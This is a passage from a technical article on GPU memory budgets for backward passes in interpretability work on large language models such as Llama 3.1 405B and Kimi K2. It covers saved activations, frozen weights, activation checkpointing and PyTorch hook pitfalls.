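The storage figure is also plausible. Three billion vectors of 7,168 numbers take 43 TB in BF16, and Goodfire stored about 33 TB after compression. That is 23% less, or 12.3 bits per number instead of 16. Lossless compression could achieve this because the exponents of BF16 activations fall in a narrow range and repeat often.

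The data rate for each server was only 14,000 × 14,336 bytes = 0.2 GB per second, and a single H200 can send 64 GB per second to CPU memory, so bandwidth can't explain the gap between six hours and a week. The staging buffer and background threads are there to keep the forward pass from waiting for each transfer, which was Goodfire's main concern.

Capturing all 61 layers at the same speed would produce 12 GB per second on each server, close to the limit of the fastest solid-state drives. Three billion tokens would fill 2,600 TB before compression.

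## The memory budget of a backward pass

A forward pass alone can discard most of its results as it goes, but a backward pass visits the layers in reverse order, so any result it uses has to stay in memory until then. For Llama 3.1 405B and the standard prompt, these saved tensors take 117 GB with frozen weights and 162 GB with trainable ones. The gradients of trainable weights take another 812 GB. All three figures are calculated from the model's dimensions.

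### What automatic differentiation saves, and why

During the forward pass, PyTorch builds a computation graph that records each operation and the tensors that appear in its derivative. An operation's input has to stay in memory only if the derivative formula contains it.

For a linear layer y = W·x, the activation gradient Wᵀ·g_y uses the weights but not x, which is needed only for the weight gradient g_y·xᵀ. If the weights are frozen, PyTorch doesn't compute the weight gradient and can drop x as soon as the layer has used it. The two calculations are independent enough to schedule separately. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's training code takes the weight gradients out of the normal backward pass and computes them while the GPUs exchange data.

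Most other operations offer no such saving. The table shows what each one has to keep when all the weights are frozen.

| Operation | Gradient passed back | Saved tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, y = W·x | Wᵀ·g_y | none besides the weights |
| Addition, y = u + v | g_y to both inputs | none |
| Multiplication, y = u ⊙ v | v ⊙ g_y and u ⊙ g_y | u and v |
| Nonlinear function, y = SiLU(x) | SiLU′(x) ⊙ g_y | x |
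| RMS norm | see below | x and one scale per token |
| Attention | a function of Q, K, V and O | Q, K, V and O |

An RMS norm, the usual kind in current models, divides each vector by its root-mean-square size r and multiplies the result by a learned vector γ. With x̂ = x / r, the gradient it passes back is

g_x = (γ ⊙ g_y − x̂ · mean(x̂ ⊙ γ ⊙ g_y)) / r

Freezing γ doesn't remove x̂ from this formula, so the norm's input still has to stay in memory. *SlimFit* (2023), a paper on reducing memory in fine-tuning, calls such activations "static" and lists the same kinds of operation: nonlinear functions, norms, the softmax, and matrix products between two activations.

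*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the saved input can be much smaller in models that use a squared ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and squares the rest. Computing its derivative requires only the positive inputs and their positions. In the Nemotron-H model, about 93% of the resulting entries are zero, and lossless compression cut memory per token by 30%. This method doesn't help with the SiLU function in Llama and Kimi K2, which produces almost no exact zeros.

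The memory saved by freezing weights depends on how the software implements each layer. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, tested several layer types in PyTorch 2.2.1. The standard linear layer dropped its input when its weights were frozen. Convolutions kept theirs even when frozen, so a network in which only the input required a gradient used as much memory as one in which every weight did. Replacing only the convolutions in an image model with versions that drop the input did not reduce memory, because the ReLU before each convolution still stored the same tensor as its own output. Replacing the ReLUs as well reduced it from 7.83 to 5.24 GiB.

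Transformers consist mostly of linear layers, so the default behavior suits them. Custom code is less predictable. For example, a fused kernel, which performs several operations in one GPU program, has its own backward code. Its developer may have written that code for training, in which case it may always save the inputs to linear layers.

### The 2022 formula

The most widely used estimate comes from Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. For one layer of a GPT-3-style model in training, with all weights trainable and 16-bit activations, they count

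saved bytes per layer = s·b·h·(34 + 5·a·s / h)

where s is the number of tokens in a prompt, b the number of prompts, h the width of the residual stream and a the number of attention heads. Each term corresponds to specific tensors:

| Part of the layer | Saved tensors | Bytes, as multiples of s·b·h |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | shared input of W_Q, W_K and W_V | 2 |
| | queries and keys | 4 |
| | values | 2 |
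| | input of the final attention matrix | 2 |
| | dropout mask | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | inputs of its two linear layers | 2 + 8 |
| | input of the nonlinear function | 8 |
| | dropout mask | 1 |
| Two norms | their inputs | 4 |
| Attention proportions | softmax output, dropout mask, masked output | (2 + 1 + 2)·a·s / h |

Dropout sets random entries to zero during training, and its mask records which ones, using one byte per entry. The 8s come from GPT-3's feed-forward block, which is four times as wide as the residual stream.

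With Llama's 128 heads, a width of 16,384 and 2,048 tokens, the last term is 5 × 128 × 2,048 / 16,384 = 80, the same value that Korthikanti and colleagues get for GPT-3. The formula gives 114 × 16,384 = 1.87 MB per token per layer, or 482 GB for the whole model. This is about three times what current software uses, mainly because modern attention code doesn't save the attention proportions. FlashAttention, the best-known example, saves Q, K, V, the output and one scaling number per head and token, then recomputes the proportions tile by tile during the backward pass.

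Dropping that term leaves a coefficient of 34, which needs three more corrections for Llama 3.1 405B and a fourth if the weights are frozen.

| Correction | Change | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 formula without attention proportions | | 34 |
| No dropout | −2 | 32 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 128 | −3.75 | 28.25 |
| Gated feed-forward block: four vectors of width 3.25h instead of two of width 4h | +10 | 38.25 |
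| Frozen weights: linear inputs dropped | −10.5 | 27.75 |

The first three corrections partly cancel, so the old coefficient of 34 still gives a plausible figure. *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (Shyam, Golubeva and Anthony, 2026) still uses it for a model with gated feed-forward blocks. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 11% too low in training and more than 20% too high with frozen weights. The error depends on the model's proportions, so listing the tensors is safer.

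### Llama 3.1 405B, line by line

This table lists every large tensor that one layer saves for one token, at two bytes per number.

| Saved tensor | Numbers | Trainable weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of the attention norm | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | 32.8 kB |
| Input of W_Q, W_K and W_V | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | dropped |
| Queries | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | 32.8 kB |
| Keys and values | 2 × 1,024 | 4.1 kB | 4.1 kB |
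| Attention output | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | 32.8 kB |
| Input of the feed-forward norm | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | 32.8 kB |
| Input of W_gate and W_up | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | dropped |
| Output of W_gate, before SiLU | 53,248 | 106.5 kB | 106.5 kB |
| The same after SiLU | 53,248 | 106.5 kB | 106.5 kB |
| Output of W_up | 53,248 | 106.5 kB | 106.5 kB |
| Their product, the input of W_down | 53,248 | 106.5 kB | dropped |
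| Total | 313,344 | 627 kB | 455 kB |

The attention output stays in both columns because FlashAttention's backward pass uses it, even though the linear layer that takes it as input could drop it. The additions to the residual stream aren't listed because addition saves no tensors for the backward pass.

Over 126 layers, the saved tensors take 79.0 MB per token with trainable weights and 57.3 MB with frozen ones, or 162 GB and 117 GB for 2,048 tokens. Freezing the weights therefore removes 27% of the saved tensors. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates about 20% for a LLaMA-shaped layer without FlashAttention, where the attention proportions add to the total, so the dropped inputs are a smaller share of it.

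*Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) provides a check on the table's method. It counts 20.67 numbers per token for each unit of width in LLaMA-2, an older model without shared key-value heads. Two of those are for the residual additions. Without them the count is 18.67, the same count the table's method gives for that model.

The second check uses a measurement by Bhatia and Dangel, who ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on eight sequences of 256 embeddings, or 2,048 tokens. With only the norms trainable, the forward pass peaked at 28.26 GiB, which is 9%, or about 3.0 GB, less than with everything trainable. The model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336, so the linear-layer inputs that are no longer stored should take 32 × 2,048 × (2 × 4,096 + 14,336) × 2 bytes = 2.95 GB.

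### When the software saves more than the table

The table assumes efficient code for each operation. Plain PyTorch versions of the same layers can save considerably more for Llama's standard prompt:

- Many norms convert their input to FP32 first and save the converted copy. At four bytes instead of two, this adds 17 GB.
- Some attention code copies each key-value head 16 times to match the number of query heads. Saving the copies instead of the originals adds 16 GB.
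- Attention code that computes the full set of proportions saves them at every layer, which takes 135 GB. If it runs the softmax in FP32 and then converts the result to BF16, it saves both versions, for a total of 406 GB.

The last item matters most for interpretability, because hooking the proportions requires this older code. In a forward pass without gradients, each layer can reuse the previous layer's space, so the proportions take up only 1.07 GB at a time. With gradients on, every layer's proportions stay in memory, even if the hook reads only one layer. If the software allows the older code to be used only for the layers under study, the proportions take up 1.07 GB for each of those layers, or three times that with an FP32 softmax.

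A fused feed-forward kernel can also store less than the table lists by keeping the outputs of W_gate and W_up and recalculating the SiLU from them during the backward pass. This removes one of the three wide vectors, or 27.5 GB, for very little extra computation.

Memory for saved tensors grows in proportion to token count. At 57.3 MB per token, Llama's saved tensors exceed its BF16 weights at about 14,200 tokens, and a prompt of 131,072 tokens would need 7.5 TB. On eight H200s with a nominal 1,128 GB, the weights and the saved tensors for one standard prompt take 929 GB. A second prompt in the batch raises this to 1,046 GB, and a third doesn't fit. Even the second may fail because of fragmentation, which leaves gaps in memory too small to use. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) puts this loss in training at 5% to 30% of the amount allocated.

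### Kimi K2

Kimi K2 uses compressed attention, so its attention rows differ. The sizes not given earlier come from a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face. For each token, the model computes a compressed key-value vector of 512 numbers and a compressed query vector of 1,536. It normalizes both, then expands them for 64 heads. In each head, a query or key has 128 numbers plus 64 for position, and a value has 128.

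| Saved tensor | Numbers per token and layer | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the two main norms | 2 × 7,168 = 14,336 | kept |
| Outputs of those norms, as linear inputs | 14,336 | dropped |
| Compressed vectors before their norms | 1,536 + 512 = 2,048 | kept |
| The same vectors after their norms | 2,048 | dropped |
| Queries and keys | 2 × 64 × 192 = 24,576 | kept |
| Values and attention output | 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 | kept |
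| W_gate output, SiLU output and W_up output in nine experts | 3 × 9 × 2,048 = 55,296 | kept |
| Their products, as inputs of W_down | 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 | dropped |
| Total | 147,456 | 112,640 kept |

With frozen weights, the backward pass needs 225 kB per token per layer. The first layer has an ordinary feed-forward block instead of experts, but it needs the same amount because its width of 18,432 equals that of nine experts of 2,048. The total for 61 layers is 13.7 MB per token, or 28 GB for the standard prompt. With trainable weights, it rises to 18.0 MB per token, or 37 GB for the prompt.

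Zhang and Su derive a formula for DeepSeek-V3, whose design K2 follows. With K2's sizes, and without the proportions and the dropout mask, their attention terms give 57,344 numbers when the weights are trainable. The table gives 59,392 for the same part, which is 2,048 more, because it includes the compressed vectors both before and after their norms, while Zhang and Su count them once.

K2 stores less than a quarter as much per token for the backward pass as Llama. It has fewer layers and a narrower residual stream, and the nine small experts it uses are together only about a third as wide as Llama's feed-forward block. Attention accounts for 45% of K2's total and 22% of Llama's if the attention norm's input is counted as part of attention. The compressed format that keeps K2's cache small doesn't reduce this memory, because attention in a backward pass normally uses the expanded keys and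 values. These contain 20,480 numbers per token and layer, ten times as many as Llama's.

### Copies that expert routing makes

The K2 table leaves out two sets of copies that depend on the MoE software. The software gathers each expert's tokens into a contiguous block so that the experts run efficiently. Each token goes to eight routed experts, so the gathered inputs hold 8 × 7,168 numbers per token, and the experts' outputs are the same size. In BF16, each set takes 2,048 × 60 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 14 GB for the standard prompt.

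The gathered inputs feed linear layers, so the backward pass doesn't need them when the weights are frozen, but the MoE kernel has to check for this to avoid saving them. The outputs are harder to drop. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a routing weight w, which the router calculates from the residual stream, and adds up the results. The derivative with respect to w is the dot product of the incoming gradient g and the expert's output W_down·a, where a is the product of the gate and up vectors. An implementation that computes this dot product directly has to save the output.

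A rearrangement avoids this:

g · (W_down·a) = (W_downᵀ·g) · a

The backward pass already computes W_downᵀ·g, apart from a factor of w, and can recompute a from the saved gate and up vectors. *SonicMoE* (2025) describes kernels that save neither set of copies and read each token from the original tensor when an expert processes it. With these kernels, activation memory equals that of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Saving both sets would double K2's total for the standard prompt from 28 to 56 GB.

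A researcher can also detach the routing weights from the graph, which treats them as constants. This removes the need to save the expert outputs, but the gradient then ignores every effect an activation has through the routing weights. Even the full gradient doesn't account for changes in which experts the router selects, because selection is discrete and has no useful derivative.

### One activation function in Kimi K3

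The company Applied Compute found a much larger excess when it set up training for Kimi K3. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, trace it to the model's activation function, SiTU, which limits both the gate vector g and the up vector u:

SiTU(g, u) = 4·tanh(g/4)·sigmoid(g) ⊙ 25·tanh(u/25)

In ordinary PyTorch, this computation is a chain of small operations, each with its own derivative formula. Automatic differentiation saves six tensors: the outputs of both tanh functions, the output of the sigmoid, the scaled tanh that multiplies the sigmoid, and the two factors of the final product. The code converts its input to FP32 for accuracy, so each tensor uses four bytes per entry.

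K3 sends each token to 16 routed experts with an inner width of 3,072. With about 100,000 tokens on a GPU, a tensor that stores the experts' inner values for every token at 4 bytes each takes 100,000 × 16 × 3,072 × 4 bytes = 19.7 GB. Six such tensors take 118 GB, so by this arithmetic a single layer accounts for all of the more than 100 GB per GPU that Feng and Bertoncini report.

Feng and Bertoncini's custom operator saves only the BF16 input, which contains g and u and is one sixth of the size. It recalculates the tanh and sigmoid values during the backward pass. It also processes the tensor in pieces, so its FP32 workspace doesn't grow with the number of tokens. They put the saving at about 90 GB per GPU, a third of a B300's memory.

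Freezing the weights wouldn't have helped, because none of the six tensors is saved to compute a parameter gradient. An attribution run on K3 would therefore have the same problem on a smaller scale. For the standard prompt, the six tensors take 2.4 GB per layer. If all 92 MoE layers save them, the total is 222 GB, compared with 37 GB for the BF16 inputs alone. It is worth checking how a new model's code implements the activation function before running the model with gradients. PyTorch's `saved_tensors_hooks` can also report each tensor as it is saved, but simply adding up the sizes counts shared tensors more than once.

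### How long activation gradients last

PyTorch normally frees each activation gradient after using it to compute the gradient at the preceding point in the model. Gradients take the most memory in the feed-forward block, where four gradients of 2,048 × 53,248 numbers can exist at once, taking 0.87 GB in total. Storing an activation gradient for each of the eleven rows in Llama's table would take 162 GB for the standard prompt, the same as the activations.

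*Sonar-MoE* (2026), a paper on training memory, reports that the backward pass frees activations as soon as it has used them. Memory for saved tensors therefore peaks at the end of the forward pass and falls during the backward pass.

A researcher can keep a gradient by calling `retain_grad()` on the activation or attaching a hook that copies the gradient. Keeping the residual stream's gradient at every layer takes 8.5 GB for Llama, but it usually doesn't raise peak memory. Each layer adds 0.07 GB of retained gradients and releases 0.93 GB of saved tensors, so the total keeps falling. Retaining gradients at every site in the table does raise the peak, because each layer then adds 1.28 GB, more than it releases.

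To get gradients of several scores from one forward pass, a researcher can set `retain_graph=True`, which keeps all the saved tensors for the next backward pass. Any retained gradients then take up memory on top of the full 117 GB.

If a hook stores a reference to a tensor that PyTorch has saved anyway, the capture uses no extra memory until the backward pass would have freed that tensor. Copying the tensor with `.clone()` uses new memory immediately. A hook that changes an activation should return a new tensor, because overwriting a saved one in place usually causes an error in the backward pass.

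### Forgetting to freeze the weights

*Sonar-MoE* notes that parameter gradients stay in memory until the optimizer step, so by the end of the backward pass the GPUs hold a gradient for every weight. An interpretability script has no optimizer step, so the gradients remain until the script deletes them. In BF16, they take 812 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and 2,080 GB for Kimi K2.

If eight H200s share the memory load evenly, the run fails partway through the backward pass. The weights take 812 GB and the saved tensors 162 GB, which leaves 154 GB at the end of the forward pass. The backward pass first adds a 4.2 GB gradient for the output matrix. Each layer then adds 6.4 GB of parameter gradients and releases only 1.3 GB of saved tensors, so memory runs out after about 30 of the 126 layers. With frozen weights, the same run peaks at about 930 GB and finishes.

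The weight gradients of an MoE layer take up memory for all its experts, even if the prompt uses only a few. Current implementations store all of a layer's experts in two large tensors, according to *Sonar-MoE*, and each tensor's gradient has the same shape as the whole tensor. For K2's routed experts, these gradients take up 34 GB per layer, even if the prompt is a single word.

The remedy is to call `model.requires_grad_(False)` before the forward pass. Calling `model.eval()` isn't enough. PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics* warns that people often mistake evaluation mode for a way to turn off gradients. A partial remedy is `torch.autograd.grad`, which avoids the 812 GB by computing gradients only for the tensors that the researcher lists. But PyTorch decides during the forward pass what to save, and if the weights are still trainable then, it also saves the inputs to the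 linear layers, which take 44 GB for the standard prompt.

### Starting a graph in a frozen model

If every weight is frozen, the forward pass runs, but calling the backward pass produces an error because there is no graph to backpropagate through.

Each PyTorch tensor has a `requires_grad` flag, and PyTorch records an operation only if at least one of its inputs has the flag set. The result then has the flag set too, so the flag spreads forward through the model. In normal use, it starts from the weights. A language model's only other input is a list of integer token IDs, which can't have gradients. If all the weights are frozen, nothing sets the flag, so PyTorch records no operations and saves no tensors for the backward pass.

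The researcher therefore has to set the flag on an activation. A hook can do this by returning `x.detach().requires_grad_()` in place of the activation `x`. Detaching separates the tensor from anything recorded earlier and makes it a leaf, the starting point of a graph. PyTorch then records every operation that depends on the leaf, and the backward pass stores the leaf's gradient in its `.grad` field.

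One such leaf is enough. If `requires_grad` is set at layer 10, the residual stream at layer 50 inherits it, so the hook there only needs to call `retain_grad()`. Detaching again at layer 50 would stop gradients from reaching layer 10.

### Recording fewer layers

The choice of the starting activation determines how many layers have to save tensors. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes the part of a network that costs activation memory as a cone downstream of whatever is trainable. In an attribution run, the flagged activation takes the place of the trainable weights. With frozen weights, the total for Llama is

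saved tensors = tokens × recorded layers × 454,656 bytes

or 0.93 GB per recorded layer for the standard prompt.

| Graph begins after | Llama 3.1 405B | Graph begins after | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the embedding | 117 GB | the embedding | 28 GB |
| layer 63 of 126 | 59 GB | layer 30 of 61 | 14 GB |
| layer 100 | 24 GB | layer 50 | 5.1 GB |
| layer 120 | 5.6 GB | layer 58 | 1.4 GB |

Starting to record the computation graph at a later layer doesn't make the gradients less accurate. The gradient at layer 100 depends on the activations there and on the layers above, and the forward pass is unchanged. However, the researcher gets no gradients for layers before the starting point.

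Detaching after layer 100 saves memory in the earlier layers only if their weights are frozen. If the weights are trainable, layers 1 to 100 record a graph as they run, and PyTorch frees it only after the detach. By then the forward pass has already used 128 GB for their saved tensors.

The graph can also end early. If the score is the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads an activation) at layer 80, the later layers have no effect on it, so the script can stop the forward pass there. A graph from layer 60 to layer 80 holds 20 layers' worth of tensors in memory, or 19 GB, however deep the model is.

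### Recording fewer tokens

Tokens after the scored position can't influence the score in a model that attends only backwards, so the simplest way to save memory is to cut them off. Removing each token saves 57 MB for Llama.

If the experiment only concerns activations near the end of the prompt, the script can process the earlier tokens without gradients and record a graph only for the rest. The earlier tokens still influence the score through their keys and values, which the script keeps in the KV cache. For example, if the first 1,900 of the 2,048 tokens are a fixed introduction, the graph for the remaining 148 takes 148 × 57.3 MB = 8.5 GB. The cached keys and values add 1.0 GB, for a total of 9.5 GB instead of 117 GB.

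The gradients are exact for activations in the last 148 tokens, because the graph includes every position that a change there can affect. This method computes no gradients for the first 1,900 tokens, so it can't show which words of the introduction mattered.

Setting `requires_grad` on the cached keys and values makes the backward pass also compute the derivative of the score with respect to each one, with all the others held fixed. These derivatives cover the direct route, in which a late token attends to an early one, but leave out the indirect routes. An early token's activation at layer 10 also affects that token's keys and values in every later layer and, through attention, those of the early tokens after it.

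The script can also recover the gradient through the indirect routes, because the early tokens affect a score at the end only through their keys and values. It runs those tokens again with gradients enabled, then starts a second backward pass from the key and value gradients that the first backward pass produced. This gives the full gradient for the early tokens. Splitting the standard prompt into two halves of 1,024 tokens in this way reduces Llama's peak memory for saved tensors from 117 GB to about 60 GB, but requires an extra forward pass over the first half. Other methods apply this kind of recomputation to layers instead of tokens.

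### Logits in the backward pass

The per-layer formulas don't include the output matrix, which comes after the last layer. Korthikanti and colleagues add 4·s·b·v bytes for FP32 logits, where v is the vocabulary size, and consider this negligible in training because the other saved tensors are much larger. The logits are not negligible when the graph covers only a few layers. Llama's logits for the standard prompt take 1.05 GB, which is more than a whole recorded layer.

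The backward pass adds a gradient the same size as the logits. Even if the score uses a single position, computing all the logits and then picking one row produces a gradient with the full 2,048 × 128,256 entries, nearly all of them zero. A score based on log-probabilities for every position keeps another tensor of this size in memory. Selecting the position before applying the output matrix, as in a forward-only run, shrinks both the logits and their gradient. The selection's gradient is still mostly zeros, but it then has the shape of the residual stream and takes 67 MB.

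## Recomputing activations and moving data to CPU memory

Most of the 117 GB of tensors that Llama 3.1 405B saves for a backward pass are unused for most of the run. Activation checkpointing deletes them and computes them again when the backward pass reaches their layer. Offloading copies them to CPU memory and back. Either method can reduce the total to below 10 GB, but both take time, and checkpointing also has side effects on hooks. Offloading works for weights too, so a single GPU can run a model several times larger than its own memory, though slowly.

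### Activation checkpointing step by step

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, first described the method for deep networks in general. The idea was older, and specialists in automatic differentiation already called it gradient checkpointing. For a plain stack of layers it has four steps:

1. The script divides the layers into segments.
2. During the forward pass, it keeps the input to each segment and discards everything computed inside.
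3. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the script runs that segment forward again from the stored input. This time it keeps every tensor that the gradients need.
4. It backpropagates through the segment, frees those tensors and moves on to the segment before.

At its peak, memory holds all the segment inputs plus the saved tensors of one segment. If every stored item has the same size, dividing n layers into m segments takes m + n/m units of memory, which is smallest when m = √n. Chen and colleagues reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB, but their runs took about 30% longer.

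"Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost" also shows that checkpointing can be applied recursively inside each segment. Activation memory then grows only with the logarithm of the depth, but the model has to run forward several more times. One level of checkpointing is enough for Llama 3.1 405B.

### The arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2

The simplest scheme makes every layer its own segment. A layer's input takes 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token, and one layer's saved tensors take 454,656 bytes with frozen weights:

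126 × 32,768 + 454,656 = 4.58 million bytes per token

Without checkpointing, the figure is 57.3 million. For the standard prompt, memory falls from 117 GB to 9.4 GB.

Longer segments store fewer inputs but recompute more layers at once. With a checkpoint every k layers,

memory per token = (126 / k) × 32,768 + k × 454,656 bytes

| Layers per segment | Stored inputs | Saved tensors of one segment | Total per token | 2,048 tokens |
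|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.13 MB | 0.45 MB | 4.58 MB | 9.4 GB |
| 2 | 2.06 MB | 0.91 MB | 2.97 MB | 6.1 GB |
| 3 | 1.38 MB | 1.36 MB | 2.74 MB | 5.6 GB |
| 6 | 0.69 MB | 2.73 MB | 3.42 MB | 7.0 GB |
| 14 | 0.29 MB | 6.37 MB | 6.66 MB | 13.6 GB |
| no checkpointing | | | 57.3 MB | 117 GB |

Memory use is lowest with three layers per checkpointed segment. The square-root rule gives about eleven, which takes 5.4 MB per token, twice the minimum. That rule holds when a stored input and a layer's saved tensors are the same size, but a Llama layer saves 13.9 times as much as its input. Correcting for this gives k = √(126 / 13.9) = 3.0.

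Checkpointing every layer of Kimi K2 takes 61 × 14,336 + 225,280 = 1.10 million bytes per token, which reduces activation memory for the standard prompt from 28 GB to 2.3 GB. Checkpointing every second layer reduces it to 1.8 GB.

Yuan and colleagues found that checkpointing every layer isn't always best. A training batch of 96 fit in GPU memory with their usual, longer segments, but ran out of memory when they stored every layer's input.

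At 2,048 tokens, using three layers per segment instead of one saves only 3.8 GB, and one layer per segment is easier to combine with hooks. Longer segments are worthwhile for long prompts. At 131,072 tokens, Llama needs 601 GB with one layer per segment and 359 GB with three.

Checkpointing doesn't reduce the memory used by the weights, so the total falls by less than the table might suggest. On eight H200s, a run with one standard prompt needs 821 GB with checkpointing, down from 929 GB. The larger benefit is in batch size, since the same server can hold at most two prompts without checkpointing, but about 20 with it while leaving a tenth of its memory free.

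### How much time recomputation takes

In training, the backward pass calculates two gradients for every weight matrix, so it takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Running the forward pass again should therefore add about a third to the total time. Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model and found that recomputation increased the time by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. They attribute the increase beyond a third to communication between GPUs, which overlapped with the calculation of weight gradients in the original backward pass. For models with 530 billion and one trillion parameters, the increase was 36%.

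Newer measurements are in the same range. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, tested recomputing every block in an MoE model. This cut activation memory by nearly two thirds and peak memory by about a quarter, but throughput fell by about a fifth, so each step took about 25% longer. When an MoE model's experts are on different GPUs, recomputing an expert layer also means sending the tokens to the experts and back a second time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid recomputing whole layers.

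In attribution with frozen weights, the backward pass calculates only activation gradients and takes about as long as the forward pass, so one more forward pass adds about half to the running time instead of a third. The added time is still short. A forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B over the standard prompt takes 2 × 405.85 billion × 2,048 = 1.66 × 10¹⁵ operations, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. At an assumed 500 trillion operations per second, about half of an H200's rated speed, this takes 3.3 seconds on one GPU, or 0.4 seconds if eight GPUs share the work evenly.

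PyTorch's recommended checkpointing mode stops recomputing a segment once it has every tensor that the gradients need. In a frozen Llama layer, the last of these tensors is computed just before the multiplication by W_down, which contains 27% of the layer's weights. With one layer per segment, recomputation can therefore skip about a quarter of the forward pass.

### Recomputing only part of a layer

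Selective recomputation discards only the tensors that take up a lot of memory but need very little computation to recreate. In 2022, the obvious target was the full set of attention proportions. Korthikanti and colleagues calculated that recomputing them would remove 70% of GPT-3's activation memory and add 2.7% more operations. When they tested one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, this added 7% to the running time, while recomputing the whole layer added 39%. On their two largest models, they combined selective recomputation with sequence parallelism, which also divides the norms' work among the GPUs, and the running time rose by only 2%.

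FlashAttention now does this by default, so the 57.3 MB per token for Llama already includes that saving. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, can also recompute individual parts of a layer, such as the norms, the experts' activation functions or the expansion of compressed keys and values, for less than 5% extra computation. Moonshot recomputed the same three parts when training Kimi K2, as well as the experts' W_down multiplications. According to *Kimi K2*, this last step was optional but prevented crashes early in training, when the router sent too many tokens to some experts. Another NVIDIA library has a "selective" setting that stores the results of attention, communication and some matrix multiplications.

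Recomputing the tensors that take little compute saves less memory in an attribution run on Llama than in a training run. Freezing the weights already removes the need to store most of these tensors, namely the norm outputs and the input of W_down. The SiLU output is the only large one left.

| Llama 3.1 405B, per token and layer | Trainable weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| All saved tensors | 627 kB | 455 kB |
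| After recomputing norms, SiLU and the product | 348 kB | 348 kB |
| Reduction | 44% | 23% |

Recomputation saves more memory in Kimi K2, even with frozen weights. Queries, keys and values take up 32,768 of the 112,640 numbers that each layer saves per token, and they can be recomputed from compressed vectors of 1,536 and 512 numbers. Recomputing these and the SiLU outputs leaves 61,440 numbers to save and reduces the total for the standard prompt from 28 GB to 15 GB. The matrices that expand the compressed vectors hold about 27 million weights, compared with the roughly 500 million that a token uses in each layer, so the extra computation is about 5% of a forward pass.

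Checkpointing the SiLU saves memory only if the checkpointed region also includes the multiplication that follows. Otherwise, the multiplication keeps the SiLU output in memory for the backward pass. Megatron Core instead frees the output of a recomputed operation as soon as the next operation has used it.

In PyTorch, a researcher can write a policy function that marks each operation's output to be kept, recomputed or sent to CPU memory. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025), a policy that keeps every output uses more memory than no checkpointing, because it also keeps outputs that aren't needed to compute gradients.

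### Hooks run twice

When PyTorch recomputes a layer during the backward pass, it calls the layer's hooks again. Recomputation starts with the last segment, so a hook that appends activations to a list collects them twice, the second time in a different order. A hook that counts its calls, for instance to patch only the third one, stops working as intended. Because PyTorch can stop recomputing early, a hook on a layer's output may run only once while hooks deeper inside the layer run twice.

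Any hook that changes an activation has to make the same change in the original forward pass and in the recomputation. According to PyTorch's documentation, a mismatch can cause an error or silently incorrect gradients. PyTorch's default check compares the number of saved tensors and their shapes, data types and devices, but not their values. A patched activation normally has the same shape as the original, so the check can miss a patch that wasn't applied during recomputation.

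When a Python `with` block attaches a hook at the start and removes it at the end, the backward pass has to run inside the block, which is easy to forget. Suppose the hook patches one head's output in layer 40, every layer is its own segment, and the script calls the backward pass after the block has ended. The gradients for layer 41 are correct, because its stored input already includes the patch. But layer 40 is recomputed without the patch, so PyTorch combines gradients from the patched run with activations from an unpatched one, and the error spreads to every earlier layer.

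Several other things can make the two runs differ:

- PyTorch restores its own random number generators before recomputing, but not Python's or NumPy's. A hook that adds noise should draw it once and reuse it.
- A KV cache that grows during the forward pass grows again during recomputation. Turning it off avoids this. If an experiment relies on cached keys and values from an earlier part of the prompt, the second run has to start from the same cache as the first.
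- In an MoE model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert if two experts have nearly equal scores. Keeping the router's choices from the first run prevents this and takes very little memory.

When the check finds a difference, the error message gives the tensor's position and both shapes. A user in the forum thread *Checkpoint() doesn't work with use_reentrant=False* posted an error in which a tensor had 512 rows in the first run and 128 in the second. Setting `debug=True` also prints the operations from both runs. To catch errors that PyTorch misses, a researcher can compare the gradients for a short prompt with and without checkpointing. At 100 tokens, Llama's saved tensors take only 5.7 GB, so the run without checkpointing fits easily.

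### Reentrant and non-reentrant mode

PyTorch has two versions of checkpointing, and the `use_reentrant` argument selects between them. The version determines whether gradients pass through the graph built in the original forward pass or the one built during recomputation, so a hook that captures gradients has to be written for the version in use.

| | Non-reentrant (`False`) | Reentrant (`True`) |
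|---|---|---|
| First run | records a graph | runs without gradients |
| Where `retain_grad()` works | on tensors from the first run | on tensors from the second run |
| `torch.autograd.grad` | works | not supported |
| Detaching a tensor inside the segment | works | causes an error in the backward pass |
| Segment whose inputs don't require gradients | allowed | gets no gradients |
| Check that both runs match | yes | no |
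| Recomputation | stops early | always runs the full segment |

PyTorch recommends the non-reentrant mode, which also suits attribution better. A hook inside a checkpointed segment can start the graph by detaching an activation only in non-reentrant mode. In either mode, the hook can instead set `requires_grad` on the embedding before the first segment begins.

The forum user's model ran without an error in reentrant mode, but its gradients may still have been wrong, because reentrant mode never makes the comparison.

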